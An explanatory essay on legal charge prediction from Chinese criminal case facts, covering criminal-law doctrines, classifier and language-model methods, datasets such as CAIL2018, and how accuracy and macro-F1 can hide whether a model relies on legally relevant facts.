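# Charge prediction as text classification, and what its accuracy does not show

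## What charge prediction is and how courts decide a charge

Charge prediction is the task of predicting, from the written facts of a criminal case, which offence a court would convict the defendant of, such as theft or robbery. Suppose a man on a bus slides a phone out of a stranger's coat pocket, and the police arrest him at the next stop. To convict him of theft, a Chinese court must find that he is old enough to be criminally responsible, that the phone was someone's property, that he stole it, and that he meant to keep it. A charge prediction program receives a description of the same events and outputs the label "theft". The match with the court's decision does not alone show that the program's output depended on anything like those conditions.

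Charge prediction is part of a wider field, legal judgment prediction, which also covers predicting which statute articles apply and how long the sentence will be. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the field to the 1950s, when researchers used 26 factual features to predict how the US Supreme Court would rule in right-to-counsel cases. They fitted their method on 14 cases and tested it on another 14. Most work on charges now uses Chinese criminal judgments. Researchers usually intend it for judges, prosecutors and lawyers, and a wrong label could lead to a defendant's wrongful conviction.

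### Charges, articles and the people who apply them

A charge is the named offence of which a defendant is accused or convicted. A numbered article of the statute defines it and sets the range of punishment. Theft falls under Article 264 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), and small changes to the bus case would put it under a different article. If the man openly snatches the phone from the owner's hand, the charge is forcible seizure, under Article 267. If he uses violence or threats to get it, the charge is robbery, under Article 263. If he finds it on a seat where the owner forgot it and refuses to give it back, Article 270 applies, and a court will hear the case only if the victim prosecutes privately.

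Guilt can also depend on the wording of a single article. The official English translation of Article 264 covers anyone who "steals or pickpockets with a weapon", which suggests that an unarmed pickpocket who takes a phone is guilty only if the phone is worth a relatively large amount or he has stolen several times. The legal information site China Justice Observer translates the same clause so that pickpocketing counts as theft in its own right, whatever the phone is worth.

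The input to a charge prediction model is the fact description, the passage of a judgment or indictment that describes what happened. In a judgment, the judge writes this passage after weighing the evidence.

China, like Germany and France, has a civil-law system, in which judges decide mainly from statutes rather than earlier decisions. According to Cui and colleagues, a civil-law prosecutor with sufficient evidence must in principle bring the charge, while a common-law prosecutor may choose not to. A civil-law judge must also give reasons for the verdict, drawn from the facts and the statute, while a common-law jury gives none. Because the judge must give reasons, it makes sense to ask whether a model's prediction rests on the same ones.

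Chinese prosecutors have some discretion over which cases go to court. Under the National People's Congress' *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the procuratorate, or prosecution service, examines whether the facts are clear, the evidence is sufficient and the charge is correct. It must drop the case if it finds no crime, and it may drop the case if the crime is minor. If it prosecutes, the court hears the case and finds the defendant guilty, innocent under the law, or innocent because the evidence is insufficient.

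When a defendant has accepted a plea, Article 201 directs the court to generally follow the prosecutor's charge, with exceptions such as when the act is not a crime or the trial points to a different offence. The charge in such a judgment may therefore be one that the prosecutor chose and the court reviewed and adopted. Researchers who train models on past judgments still treat these charges as the court's own decisions.

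### The four-element theory

Article 264 contains nothing about the thief's age or state of mind. Judges need a doctrine that assembles the conditions for a crime from the whole of the law, and the dominant one in China is the four-element theory, which Chinese jurists took over from the Soviet Union after 1949. Under this theory an act is a crime only if a subject, an object, conduct and a mental state are all present at once. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, work the elements through for theft:

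- The subject is the person who commits the offence and can bear responsibility for it. For theft, this is anyone who has reached the age of 16.
- The object is whatever the law protects and the offence harms, here public or private property.
- The conduct is the harmful behaviour, here stealing a large amount of property or stealing repeatedly.
- The mental state is intent, with the purpose of possessing the property illegally.

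A judge sometimes needs a particular charge in mind to check an element, such as the defendant's age. Article 17 of the same *Criminal Law* (2020) makes people aged 14 and 15 responsible for robbery and a short list of other grave crimes, but not for theft. A 15-year-old boy who steals a phone from someone's pocket therefore commits no crime, but he does if he threatens the owner with a knife to get it.

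An and colleagues also give a case in which an element is missing. A sits next to B on a bus, and B's wallet slips out of a pocket just before B gets off. A picks it up and gets off to return it but cannot find B, who notices the loss and calls the police. The police arrest A on suspicion of theft. An and colleagues find three elements present but the mental state absent, because A never meant to keep the wallet, so A is innocent. Picking up a dropped wallet is arguably not stealing, in which case the conduct element is missing too, but that would not change the result. Intent is difficult for a judge or a program to identify because it cannot be seen, as a hand in a pocket can. A judge has to infer it from circumstances, such as A's getting off to look for the owner.

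### The three-stage test

German criminal law scholars developed a different method, with a fixed order of questions. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Beyond Guilt*, the judge asks whether the conduct fits the definition of the offence, then whether it was unlawful, and then whether the person is culpable. If the answer to any question is no, the judge acquits.

Zhang and colleagues take their examples from Chinese law. Illegal logging requires felling at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so a defendant who felled 3 does not meet the definition. A defendant who injures someone in self-defence meets the definition of intentional injury, but the act is not unlawful. A defendant who is too young, or whose mental illness prevented any control over the act, may have committed an unlawful act that meets the definition, but is not culpable. Zhang and colleagues also treat being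 deaf, mute or blind as removing culpability, but under Article 19 of the Criminal Law the act is still a crime, though a court may reduce or waive the punishment.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tries to make language models less likely to convict. To keep the stages separate, it uses a first-stage instruction that forbids the model from considering self-defence or insanity. The model must answer "yes" if the conduct fits the offence, even where a defence plainly exists. This stage also covers the defendant's state of mind, so the man with the wallet would go free here, before defences were considered. The four elements, by contrast, have no separate place for self-defence, which Chinese law treats in its own article.

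The three-stage and four-element tests usually lead to the same verdict. Jiao Xupeng (焦, 2023) accepts this in *犯罪论体系的评价标准*, but argues that judges can and do follow the order of the three stages, while they may not follow the order of the four elements. On this view, the three-stage test makes judges more likely to reason in the same way, and so to decide similar cases alike.

### Which courts use which doctrine

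Eric Hilgendorf, in his preface to Jiang's *Strafrecht und Empirie* (2021), lists Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Greece, Turkey, Latin America, Japan and South Korea as places that use the three-stage test, and adds that China now follows. Wang (王), in *兩岸犯罪成立要件之比較*, places Taiwan in the same tradition, while mainland China turned to the Soviet model after 1949.

Sources disagree about which framework mainland Chinese courts use. An and colleagues, citing a 2011 study, write that nearly all Chinese criminal judges use the four elements. Zhang and colleagues list China with Germany and Japan as countries where judges apply the three stages. An essay first published in 2016 by Su Jiang, who teaches criminal law at Peking University, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Jiang describes a long dispute between scholars who want to adopt the German and Japanese three-stage system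 and those who want to keep the Soviet four-element system, and concludes that the Soviet system still dominates in court. Jiao found in 2023 that the dispute had quieted on the surface but remained unresolved.

The better evidence therefore favours the four-element theory as a description of what mainland judges do, though that evidence is about a decade old and the three-stage test may have gained ground since. The disagreement matters for charge prediction because An and colleagues test models against four elements and Zhang and colleagues against three stages, so the two groups hold models to slightly different standards when they speak of reasoning as a judge does.

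### The presumption of innocence

Either doctrine sets out what the prosecution has to prove. Under the presumption of innocence, the defendant is innocent until proven guilty, and doubt counts in the defendant's favour. In China, Article 12 of the *Criminal Procedure Law* (2018) provides that nobody is guilty without a court's judgment, and the rule on insufficient evidence requires an acquittal when the prosecution fails to prove guilt. On 2 November 2026 the country's top legislature began deliberating a draft amendment that would strengthen the presumption of innocence, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). Sun, Li and Liu (孙, 李 and 刘, 2026) report in *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改* that the draft adds an explicit ban on presuming guilt.

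An and colleagues argue that a judge who checks that all four elements are present before convicting is thereby presuming innocence. The connection is reasonable but loose. A court acquits both when the facts do not meet the legal definition of an element and when the evidence does not prove it. A fact description mostly bears on the definition, because the judge writes it after settling the evidence.

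### Text classifiers and language models

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, as a spam filter does with email. Most charge prediction research uses a text classifier, with the fact description as the text and a list of charges as the labels. The program converts the words into numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable weights, and scores each charge. It then predicts the charge with the highest score.

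Researchers train the program on past judgments. They compare its scores with the charge the court recorded, then adjust the weights slightly so that the recorded charge would score higher next time. After many rounds, they test the program on judgments they had held back. Some researchers start from a model already trained on a large amount of text, such as Lawformer, which was trained on many Chinese legal cases before being trained to predict charges.

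The basic method of charge prediction does not use the Criminal Law. Training favours any pattern in the wording that helps match the recorded charge, whether or not the pattern is legally relevant. If most theft cases in the training set mention a pocket, the word "pocket" will raise the theft score. The standard Chinese datasets also consist of convictions, so a classifier trained on them has no label for "not guilty".

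A large language model is a much bigger program that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then adjust to follow instructions. It can produce any text, not only a label from a list. To get a charge from it, a researcher writes an instruction, called a prompt, and adds the fact description. The prompt in *MultiJustice* (2025), a dataset of Chinese cases with several defendants or several charges, tells the model to simulate a judge and name the charge in a set format, without explanation. The user then gets only a charge, as with a classifier. *JPO* (2026) sought reasons as well. It trained a language model on four-step rationales written by another model, then rewarded it for legal accuracy, complete reasoning and consistency between steps.

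### The judge's answer and the judge's reasons

A model's decision logic is the set of input features its output depends on and the way those features combine. For a judge who applies the four-element theory, the features are the four elements, and all are required, so overwhelming evidence on three cannot make up for the absence of the fourth. A classifier may instead add up evidence, so that with enough theft-like wording, a missing intent lowers the theft score slightly but does not change the label. An and colleagues ask whether a model's "intrinsic decision mechanism" corresponds to the decision logic of human judges.

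A model can predict the same charge as the court without relying on the legal conditions the court applied. Comparing labels shows only whether the charges match, as when a court convicts a man of theft for taking a phone from someone's pocket on a bus and the model also returns "theft". To test whether the model relies on the legal conditions, someone has to change the legally relevant facts, keep the rest the same, and check whether the label changes when it should. For example, if the man took the phone because he mistook it for his own, he had no intent to steal, and a model that relies on the legal conditions should no longer return "theft", even though the other facts are the same.

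Stating the reasons for a charge is a separate ability. A classifier might depend on the right features and still return only a label. A language model can write a fluent paragraph on subject, object, conduct and mental state because it has processed many such paragraphs, but that paragraph need not describe what produced the label. In the case of the man with the wallet, it could answer "theft" and cite an intent to keep the wallet that appears nowhere in the facts.

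## Turning a criminal case into a classification problem

Researchers turn a criminal case into a classification problem by choosing the text the program receives, the charges it can return and how training penalizes wrong answers. Several of these technical choices also settle legal questions in advance, such as whether a defendant can be guilty of two offences at once.

### The formal task

*Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats a fact description as a sequence of words x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each from a fixed vocabulary. The task is to find a function f that assigns each x one charge f(x) from a set Y of possible charges. Chinese text has no spaces, so a separate program first divides it into words.

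The model computes a score z for each charge, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k), with the sum running over every charge k in Y.

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and f(x) is the charge with the highest one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over the training cases. The loss for a case is −log p(c | x), where c is the charge that the court recorded. It is close to 0 when the model gives that charge a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

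Hu and colleagues illustrate the task with a defendant who pried open the door of a company dormitory and took two phones, a wallet and a tablet. The defendant was about to leave when the victim appeared, and attacked the victim to get away. The right charge is robbery, because Article 269 of the Criminal Law treats a thief who uses violence to avoid arrest as a robber. Suppose Y contains only three charges and a half-trained model produces the invented scores in the second column below.

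| Charge | Score | Probability | Score after one update | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Robbery | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| Forcible seizure | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The model first predicts theft, and its loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.41. The update subtracts each charge's probability from its score, then adds 1 to the score of the court's charge. This changes the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The model now predicts robbery, with a loss of about 0.60. Real training instead changes the weights that produce the scores, and by much smaller amounts per case.

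Nothing in this calculation refers to violence, so the update can raise the robbery score through "dormitory" as well as through "attacked". Only other cases in the data, such as dormitory thefts without violence, can weaken the wrong connection between "dormitory" and robbery.

### One charge or several

Softmax gives the charges probabilities that sum to one, so a higher probability for theft leaves less for the others. That suits data in which every case has exactly one charge. Hu and colleagues produced such data by removing every case with more than one charge, because they thought these cases would make the task too complex. Each remaining case has a single right answer, which makes training and scoring simple.

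However, courts do convict people of several offences in one judgment. A researcher can allow for this by scoring each charge separately with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and returning every charge above a threshold. Paul, Goyal and Ghosh (2020) did this in *Automatic Charge Identification from Facts* for 20 frequent charges in judgments of the Supreme Court of India, with a threshold of 0.5. The sigmoid converts the first scores in the table to 0.88 for theft, 0.73 for robbery and exactly 0.50 for forcible seizure, which is not above the threshold, so the output is theft and robbery. That would be right for someone who picked a pocket one day and robbed a shop the next, but it is wrong for the dormitory case, which the law treats as one robbery. Separate scoring allows for several convictions, but it no longer pushes the model to choose between charges that exclude each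 other.

In *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (2017), Luo, Feng and colleagues kept softmax, divided the training target equally among a defendant's charges, and returned every charge with a probability above 0.4. In their pilot experiments, this worked better than a separate yes-or-no decision for each charge. However, the probabilities add up to 1, so at most two charges can exceed 0.4 and be returned.

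Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Wei and Lin (2019), in *An External Knowledge Enhanced Multi-label Charge Prediction Approach with Label Number Learning*, trained a small additional network to estimate how many charges a case has, then predicted that many of the top-ranked charges. On test cases with two or more charges, this raised one standard classifier's micro-F1 from 77.4% to 82.5%. Micro-F1 pools all predictions and penalizes both wrong and missed charges.

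How much it matters how a study handles cases with more than one charge depends on the sample. Such cases make up only 3.56% of Luo and colleagues' data. In the smaller version of the CAIL2018 dataset that Wei and Lin used, they make up about 22% of the training data but about 6% of the test data.

### The charge alone, or with the article and the sentence

A Chinese criminal judgment also names the law articles that the court applied and the sentence. Researchers can train a model to predict the charge alone or all three together. The main argument for predicting them together is that they should agree. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a defendant who lit a pile of weeds in a field and started a forest fire. A model that predicted the three outputs in parallel returned Article 115, arson and a sentence of one to two years. These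 conflict, because arson under Article 115 carries at least 10 years. The paper's own model, TopJudge, bases the charge on the article and the sentence on both. It returned Article 115, negligently causing a fire and a sentence of up to six months, as the court had decided.

Article 115 covers both offences, which differ in the defendant's mental state. TopJudge got this case right, but agreement among its outputs does not show that it relied on facts about intent.

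When Luo and colleagues gave their model the law articles that the court had cited, its micro-F1 on charges rose from 90.2% to 98.5%. The right articles nearly determine the charge, so most of the difficulty is in finding them.

Predicting the charge alone has advantages too. Luo and colleagues found that giving article selection more weight in training kept improving article prediction, but beyond a point it made charge prediction worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* that current methods predict articles and charges well but none predicts sentences satisfactorily. A sentence can depend on details outside the statute, such as a provincial rule in Hunan that classifies a fraud of 50,000 yuan as "huge". Chen and colleagues therefore treat sentencing as a separate task.

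### One defendant or several

Most datasets contain only cases with a single defendant. Luo and colleagues explain that when there are several defendants, matching each fact to the right one is difficult and expensive, whereas with one defendant a program can pair facts and charges automatically. They acknowledge that leaving out the other cases may change the mix of charges. Offences usually committed in groups are likely to be underrepresented.

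When a case has several defendants, the text x alone may not determine the charges, so the model also needs the defendant's name as input. If one man takes a phone on a bus while his companion knows nothing about it, the same description must yield theft for the first man and no charge for the second. The prompts in *MultiJustice* include the defendant's name. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines the output as a list of each defendant's articles, charges and prison term. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of models that write whole judgments, uses a program to extract the charges for each named defendant, leaving out allegations that the judgment does not adopt.

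This version of the task is closer to what a court does, but a researcher can no longer tell from the judgment's layout alone which facts belong to which person.

### How researchers build the data

The most widely used dataset is CAIL2018, named after the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, a public website of the Supreme People's Court. They kept only judgments with a single defendant, which excluded documents such as notices and conciliation statements. They also removed charges and law articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, such as jailbreak and insulting the national flag. This left 2,676,075 cases, with 183 law articles and 202 charges.

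A program labelled these cases automatically. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so the program can take the fact section as the input and use regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to find the charge, the articles and the prison term in the court's decision. The method appears to copy this information reliably. Hu and colleagues used it on a similar collection, checked the extracted charges manually and found few mistakes.

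Xiao and colleagues also removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law from the labels because they considered these articles unrelated to specific charges, although Article 102 defines treason. The removed articles include Article 17, on the age of responsibility, and Article 20, on self-defence. A model trained on CAIL2018 therefore cannot return either article, even in a case that depends on it.

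Other researchers filtered their data differently, which changed the list of possible charges. Where a team built several versions of its dataset, the table shows the largest.

| Dataset | Cases | Charges | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 60,000 | 50 | Several defendants; charges with 80 or fewer training cases count as "other" |
| Hu and colleagues | 383,697 | 149 | Several charges; charges with fewer than 10 cases |
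| Zhong and colleagues (TopJudge) | 1,007,744 | 99 | Several defendants or charges; charges with 100 or fewer cases |
| Xiao and colleagues (CAIL2018) | 2,676,075 | 202 | Several defendants; charges with fewer than 30 cases |

Even CAIL2018 is heavily skewed, with ten charges making up 79.0% of the cases, which affects how to interpret any score on it.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition in which the dataset was first used. The organisers collected 35,922 new judgments for the final test after the teams had submitted their models, so no team could have trained on them. The best entry reached a micro-F1 of 96.2% on charges. Most teams used ordinary text classification networks and combined several by voting or averaging.

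CAIL2018's fact descriptions are much shorter than those in typical cases, and the law has changed since it was compiled. For *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 150,000 judgments from 2014 to early 2024 and excluded cases under articles that legislators had since amended. After balancing the categories, they had 101,544 cases. Many researchers still use CAIL2018 and filter it further. Chen and colleagues, for instance, removed cases with several charges or articles and sampled 82,138 of the rest.

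### Classifiers up to 2024

Early programs mostly counted words and phrases. Luo and colleagues replaced the counting with a neural network and added the text of the law. Their model works in four steps:

1. A set of 321 simple word-based classifiers, one per law article, selects the 20 articles most likely to apply. These 20 contain about 94% of the articles that the courts cited.
2. A recurrent network, which processes text word by word in both directions, converts the fact description into a list of numbers called a vector. An attention mechanism gives each word and sentence a weight, so that some contribute more than others.
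3. A similar network converts the 20 articles into a second vector. Here the attention weights depend on the facts, so the same article can count for a lot in one case and little in another.
4. The model joins the two vectors and computes softmax probabilities over the charges.

Adding the articles raised the network's micro-F1 only slightly, from 89.3% with the facts alone to 90.2% for the full model. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model may learn some of the courts' logic from large numbers of facts paired with charges. It is also possible that the wording of a fact description separates most charges without any legal logic.

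On 100 news reports labelled by law students, the neural network's micro-F1 fell to 79.1%, while that of a word-counting classifier fell from 85.0% to 57.3%. One reason is that journalists use words that judges rarely do, such as a colloquial term for "beat up", which the neural network could connect with the formal word for hitting.

TopJudge, from the following year, links the outputs. One network converts the facts into a vector, and separate components then predict the article, the charge and the sentence, in that order. Each component starts from the internal state of the ones it depends on. Training minimises the sum of the three losses. When Zhong and colleagues removed the link between article and charge on one of their datasets, performance fell mainly on rare charges. Accuracy, the share of test cases in which the predicted charge matched the court's, fell only from 95.6% to 94.9%.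 Macro-F1, which averages the scores of the individual charges so that rare ones count as much as common ones, fell from 70.9% to 60.2%.

Zhong and colleagues present this order as the one judges follow. The resemblance is limited, because the model passes a vector of numbers from the article to the charge, rather than a legal condition that the facts must meet. Judges also work in the other direction, for example when they need a possible charge in mind to check the defendant's age.

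Hu and colleagues used ten attributes to help a model predict rare and easily confused charges. The attributes included violence, death, physical injury, intent and the purpose of illegal possession. Three master's students in criminal law chose them by studying pairs of charges that a basic model confused. The students marked each of the 149 charges "yes", "no" or "not available" for every attribute, which took less than 10 hours. The model predicts the attributes and the charge together, with a separate set of attention weights for each attribute. On the smallest dataset, macro-F1 for charges with 10 or fewer cases rose from 32.6% to 49.7%, while overall accuracy rose only from 92.7% to 93.4%.

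Attributes such as violence and intent resemble the elements of a crime, but Hu and colleagues assigned them to charges, not to individual cases. Each robbery case is labeled violent because the court called it robbery. The model may learn which words go with violence, but its training data contain no independent label for whether violence occurred in a given case.

*Creating Auxiliary Representations from Charge Definitions for Criminal Charge Prediction* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the statutory definitions of the charges instead. Its model connects ordinary phrases, such as "took out a knife to poke the victim", with formal terms like "use violence".

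Researchers then turned to pretrained encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT first learns to fill in hidden words across a large body of general text, and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a specific task. It can process only 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Lawformer* that 64% of Chinese criminal and civil cases were longer. Their model, also called Lawformer, connects each token only with nearby ones and uses one special token to gather information from the whole text. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, and it can process thousands of tokens.

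On criminal cases of realistic length, Lawformer predicted charges with a micro-F1 of 95.4% and a macro-F1 of 72.1%, compared with 94.8% and 68.2% for BERT. BERT processed only the first 512 tokens of each description, although descriptions averaged more than 900. The opening often seems to be enough to identify a common charge, even if a judge would need facts from the rest.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

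Much recent work uses a large language model, most simply by prompting it without further training. Kang, Gong and colleagues compared the methods on 7,050 of their newer cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) predicted the right charge in 43.6% of them, while TopJudge, trained on the same collection, did so in 75.1%. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 13.4% to 51.5%.

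These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models to predict criminal sentences, model size made a large difference. Accuracy on CAIL2018 rose from 11.4% for the smallest model to 38.1% for the largest, compared with 42.3% for a fine-tuned BERT. Part of the remaining gap may exist because a trained classifier can learn the courts' habits from thousands of their decisions, which a prompted model may never have processed.

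Researchers can also supply the model with legal material. Kang, Gong and colleagues built JurisMMA, in which several copies of a language model play roles such as judge, assistant and defence counsel. The assistant retrieves statutes, charge definitions and earlier cases. With GPT-4o, JurisMMA reached 88.2% accuracy on charges. Without the retrieved material, accuracy fell to 80.1% and macro-F1 fell from 60.3% to 18.7%, so retrieval mattered most for the less common charges.

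Kang, Gong and colleagues predict the charge with a formula that combines two similarities, one between a candidate charge and the facts and one between that charge and the charges in the retrieved cases. This is still classification by resemblance, with past cases supplied at the time of prediction. The retrieved cases came from the same collection as the test cases, and they do not report excluding the test cases from retrieval, so the result may be somewhat too high.

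Other systems use retrieval to narrow the candidates. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) has the model list charges with an estimated probability above 30% before it searches. *GLARE* (2025) adds charges to the model's first list, supplies reasoning from similar cases, and lets the model search the web for ways to tell two charges apart. *PROSLEX* (2026) retrieves similar cases as examples for a model that identifies the relevant sections of the Indian Penal Code.

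The model's search queries can decide the result. Yang and colleagues describe a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Under Chinese law, whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the owner intended in handing the phone over. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses that point. They also found that a model often settles on one charge early and keeps running searches related to it. LegalEvolver therefore rewards the model during training for good searches as well as for correct predictions.

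*JPO*, which rewards a model for consistent reasoning, shows how hard it is to automate a legal check. To judge whether the facts support an article, it uses a simple statistical model of which facts accompany which articles in past cases. An article can therefore earn a high reward because it usually appears with similar facts, even if the facts don't meet its conditions. The automatic scores still agreed fairly well with three legal experts' ratings in a blind study (correlations of 0.64 to 0.72). The paper describes the scores as approximations that do not capture why particular facts satisfy a statute.

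### What the set-up assumes

Whichever model researchers choose, the usual set-up makes four assumptions before training starts:

- The facts are settled. If the description says that the defendant attacked the victim, the model has no way to find that the witness was mistaken. Zhong, Guo and colleagues add that it can also omit circumstances that matter for the sentence, such as the defendant being a minor.
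- A crime occurred. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the charges, so even a description of lawful conduct receives a charge. Cases that prosecutors drop never enter the data at all. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) collects 4,630 cases from the stage at which prosecutors decide whether to go to court, and its model must choose between prosecution and three kinds of non-prosecution.
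- The right charge is on the list. CAIL2018 has 202 charges, while the list that Kang, Gong and colleagues compiled for JurisMMA has 483. A classifier trained on CAIL2018 will give a jailbreak case some other label, and it cannot return an offence that legislators created later.
- The court's label is correct. The label may instead reflect a plea or a mistake by the court. If a court wrongly convicted someone of theft, training penalises the model for giving theft a low probability.

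## What accuracy measures and why it leaves the model's reasons open

Researchers usually use one or two scores to summarize how well a model's labels match the court's. The choice of score matters a lot when a few charges make up most of the cases. But none of the usual scores depends on how the model arrived at a label.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cases, and the courts decided 600 of them as forcible seizure and 400 as robbery. This invented table shows how a model labels them.

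| | Model's label: seizure | Model's label: robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Court's charge: seizure (600) | 590 | 10 |
| Court's charge: robbery (400) | 30 | 370 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the two labels match, here 960 of 1,000, or 96%.

Precision and recall are each calculated for a single charge. The model's precision on robbery is the share of its robbery labels that match the court's, 370 of 380, or 97.4%. Its recall on robbery is the share of the court's robbery cases that it labelled as robbery, 370 of 400, or 92.5%. Raising one can lower the other. If the model labelled every case as robbery, its recall would rise to 100%, but its precision would fall to 40%.

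The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. In the example it is 94.9% for robbery and 96.7% for seizure. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the charges, here 95.8%. Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all the charges before computing F1. When every case has one charge and the model returns one charge, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each mistake adds one wrong charge and one missed charge.

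Accuracy and macro-F1 are almost equal in the example because both charges are common, but they can differ widely in CAIL2018. The dataset's ten most common charges make up 79.0% of the cases, and its ten rarest only 0.12%, or about 3,200. Mislabelling every case of the ten rarest charges lowers accuracy by 0.12 percentage points but lowers macro-F1 by about five, because macro-F1 gives each of the 202 charges the same weight. A model that recognised only the ten most common charges would have an accuracy of 79% and a macro-F1 of at most 5%.

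In the first results on the dataset, Xiao and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on 1.7 million cases and tested them on another 965,219. A convolutional neural network, which detects short word patterns, had the best accuracy, 97.6%. Its average recall across charges was only 21.4%, about what a model would get by recognising 43 of the 202 charges perfectly and never finding the rest. An older word-counting method had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but an average recall of 56.2%. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network, although its average recall was less than half that of the older method.

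Macro-F1 has weaknesses too. A random sample of 4,000 CAIL2018 cases would contain about five from the ten rarest charges combined, so a charge's score can be 0 or 100% depending on a single case. Macro-F1 also gives a charge that courts see a few times a year as much weight as theft, which may not match a busy court's priorities.

### Scores on CAIL2018

In 2022, An and colleagues compared five trained models on a version of CAIL2018 to which they had added 462 innocent cases. The models' scores are now mainly of historical interest.

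| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| TopJudge | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' attribute model | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| Lawformer | 91.0% | 83.8% |

The first three models are within half a point of one another on accuracy, but the attribute model is 11 points ahead of TopJudge on macro-F1, which fits its purpose, since Hu and colleagues designed it for rare charges. The macro-F1 reported for Lawformer is about a point higher than its average precision and recall allow. An average of F1 scores cannot exceed the F1 computed from average precision and average recall, which is 82.7% for An and colleagues' figures (84.4% and 81.1%). The discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

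General language models have since caught up without any training on this task. *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, the 2026 paper that introduced a benchmark of prosecutors' decisions, also tested seven models on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, with one answer per case and no retrieved material. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.84, Qwen3.6-Max 0.82, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 0.78 and GPT-5.4 0.68. Two smaller open models scored 0.74 and 0.30. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is roughly equal to Lawformer's, though the two were tested on different cases.

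Later in 2026 *JPO* reported a charge F1 of 89.7 on CAIL2018 for its own model, against 82.4 for VERDICT, a recent system of several cooperating language models. The paper also notes that researchers compute "macro-F1" differently. Most earlier work averages over charges, while *JPO*'s main results average an F1 score computed for each case. If a case has one charge and the model returns one, its F1 is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the average over such cases equals accuracy. A reader who compares two macro-F1 scores without checking the formulas may be comparing accuracy with a measure on which it is much harder to score well.

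Another way to deal with uneven charges is to change the test set. For LegalEvolver, Yang and colleagues drew cases evenly across charges, 1,000 from CAIL2018 and 2,000 from a dataset of cases with several defendants, covering 201 charges in all. On a perfectly even test set, accuracy equals the average recall across charges, so rare charges count as much as common ones. But the score no longer estimates how often the model would be right on the cases that come to court. Keeping the real proportions is also defensible, and *The Cases LJP Never Sees* does so in its own benchmark, asking readers to look at the score for each class.

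A model can also score high on the charge and much lower on the law. In *ChJGBench*, where models write whole judgments, eight of the nine scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the charge in criminal cases, but between 0.50 and 0.75 on the law articles. GPT-5.4 scored 0.97 and 0.64. Part of the gap is probably due to judgments also citing articles on matters other than the charge, such as surrender and probation. Still, the models usually got the charge right in judgments whose legal basis did not fully match the court's.

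### How different rules get the same score

Accuracy measures how often the model's charge matches the court's. An accuracy of 96% means that the two differ in 4% of cases, provided that the mix of cases is the same as in the test set. The score doesn't show which cases make up the 4%, or why the charges match in the rest.

The same reasoning applies to any two models. Write c(x) for the court's charge in case x, and let f and g be two models with accuracies a and b. Wherever f and g give different charges, at least one of them differs from the court. Therefore

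P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b).

Two models that are both 96% accurate can disagree on up to 8% of cases. They can also agree on every test case and still follow different rules, if the rules differ only on cases missing from the test set.

Suppose that 10 of the 600 seizures in the invented table mention a knife, and that 370 of the 400 robberies do. If the model predicts robbery whenever the text mentions a knife and seizure otherwise, it produces exactly the numbers in the table, with an accuracy of 96%.

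In law, robbery differs from seizure by the use of violence or threats, though Article 267 also treats someone who carries a weapon while snatching property as a robber. So in the ten seizures that mention a knife, the knife must have some other role, such as being part of the shopping in a stolen bag. In the 30 robberies without a knife, the robber may have used fists or threatened to push the victim down the stairs. These are the only 40 cases in which the mention of a knife and the legal test lead to different charges, so only they can distinguish the two rules, and the model gets all 40 wrong.

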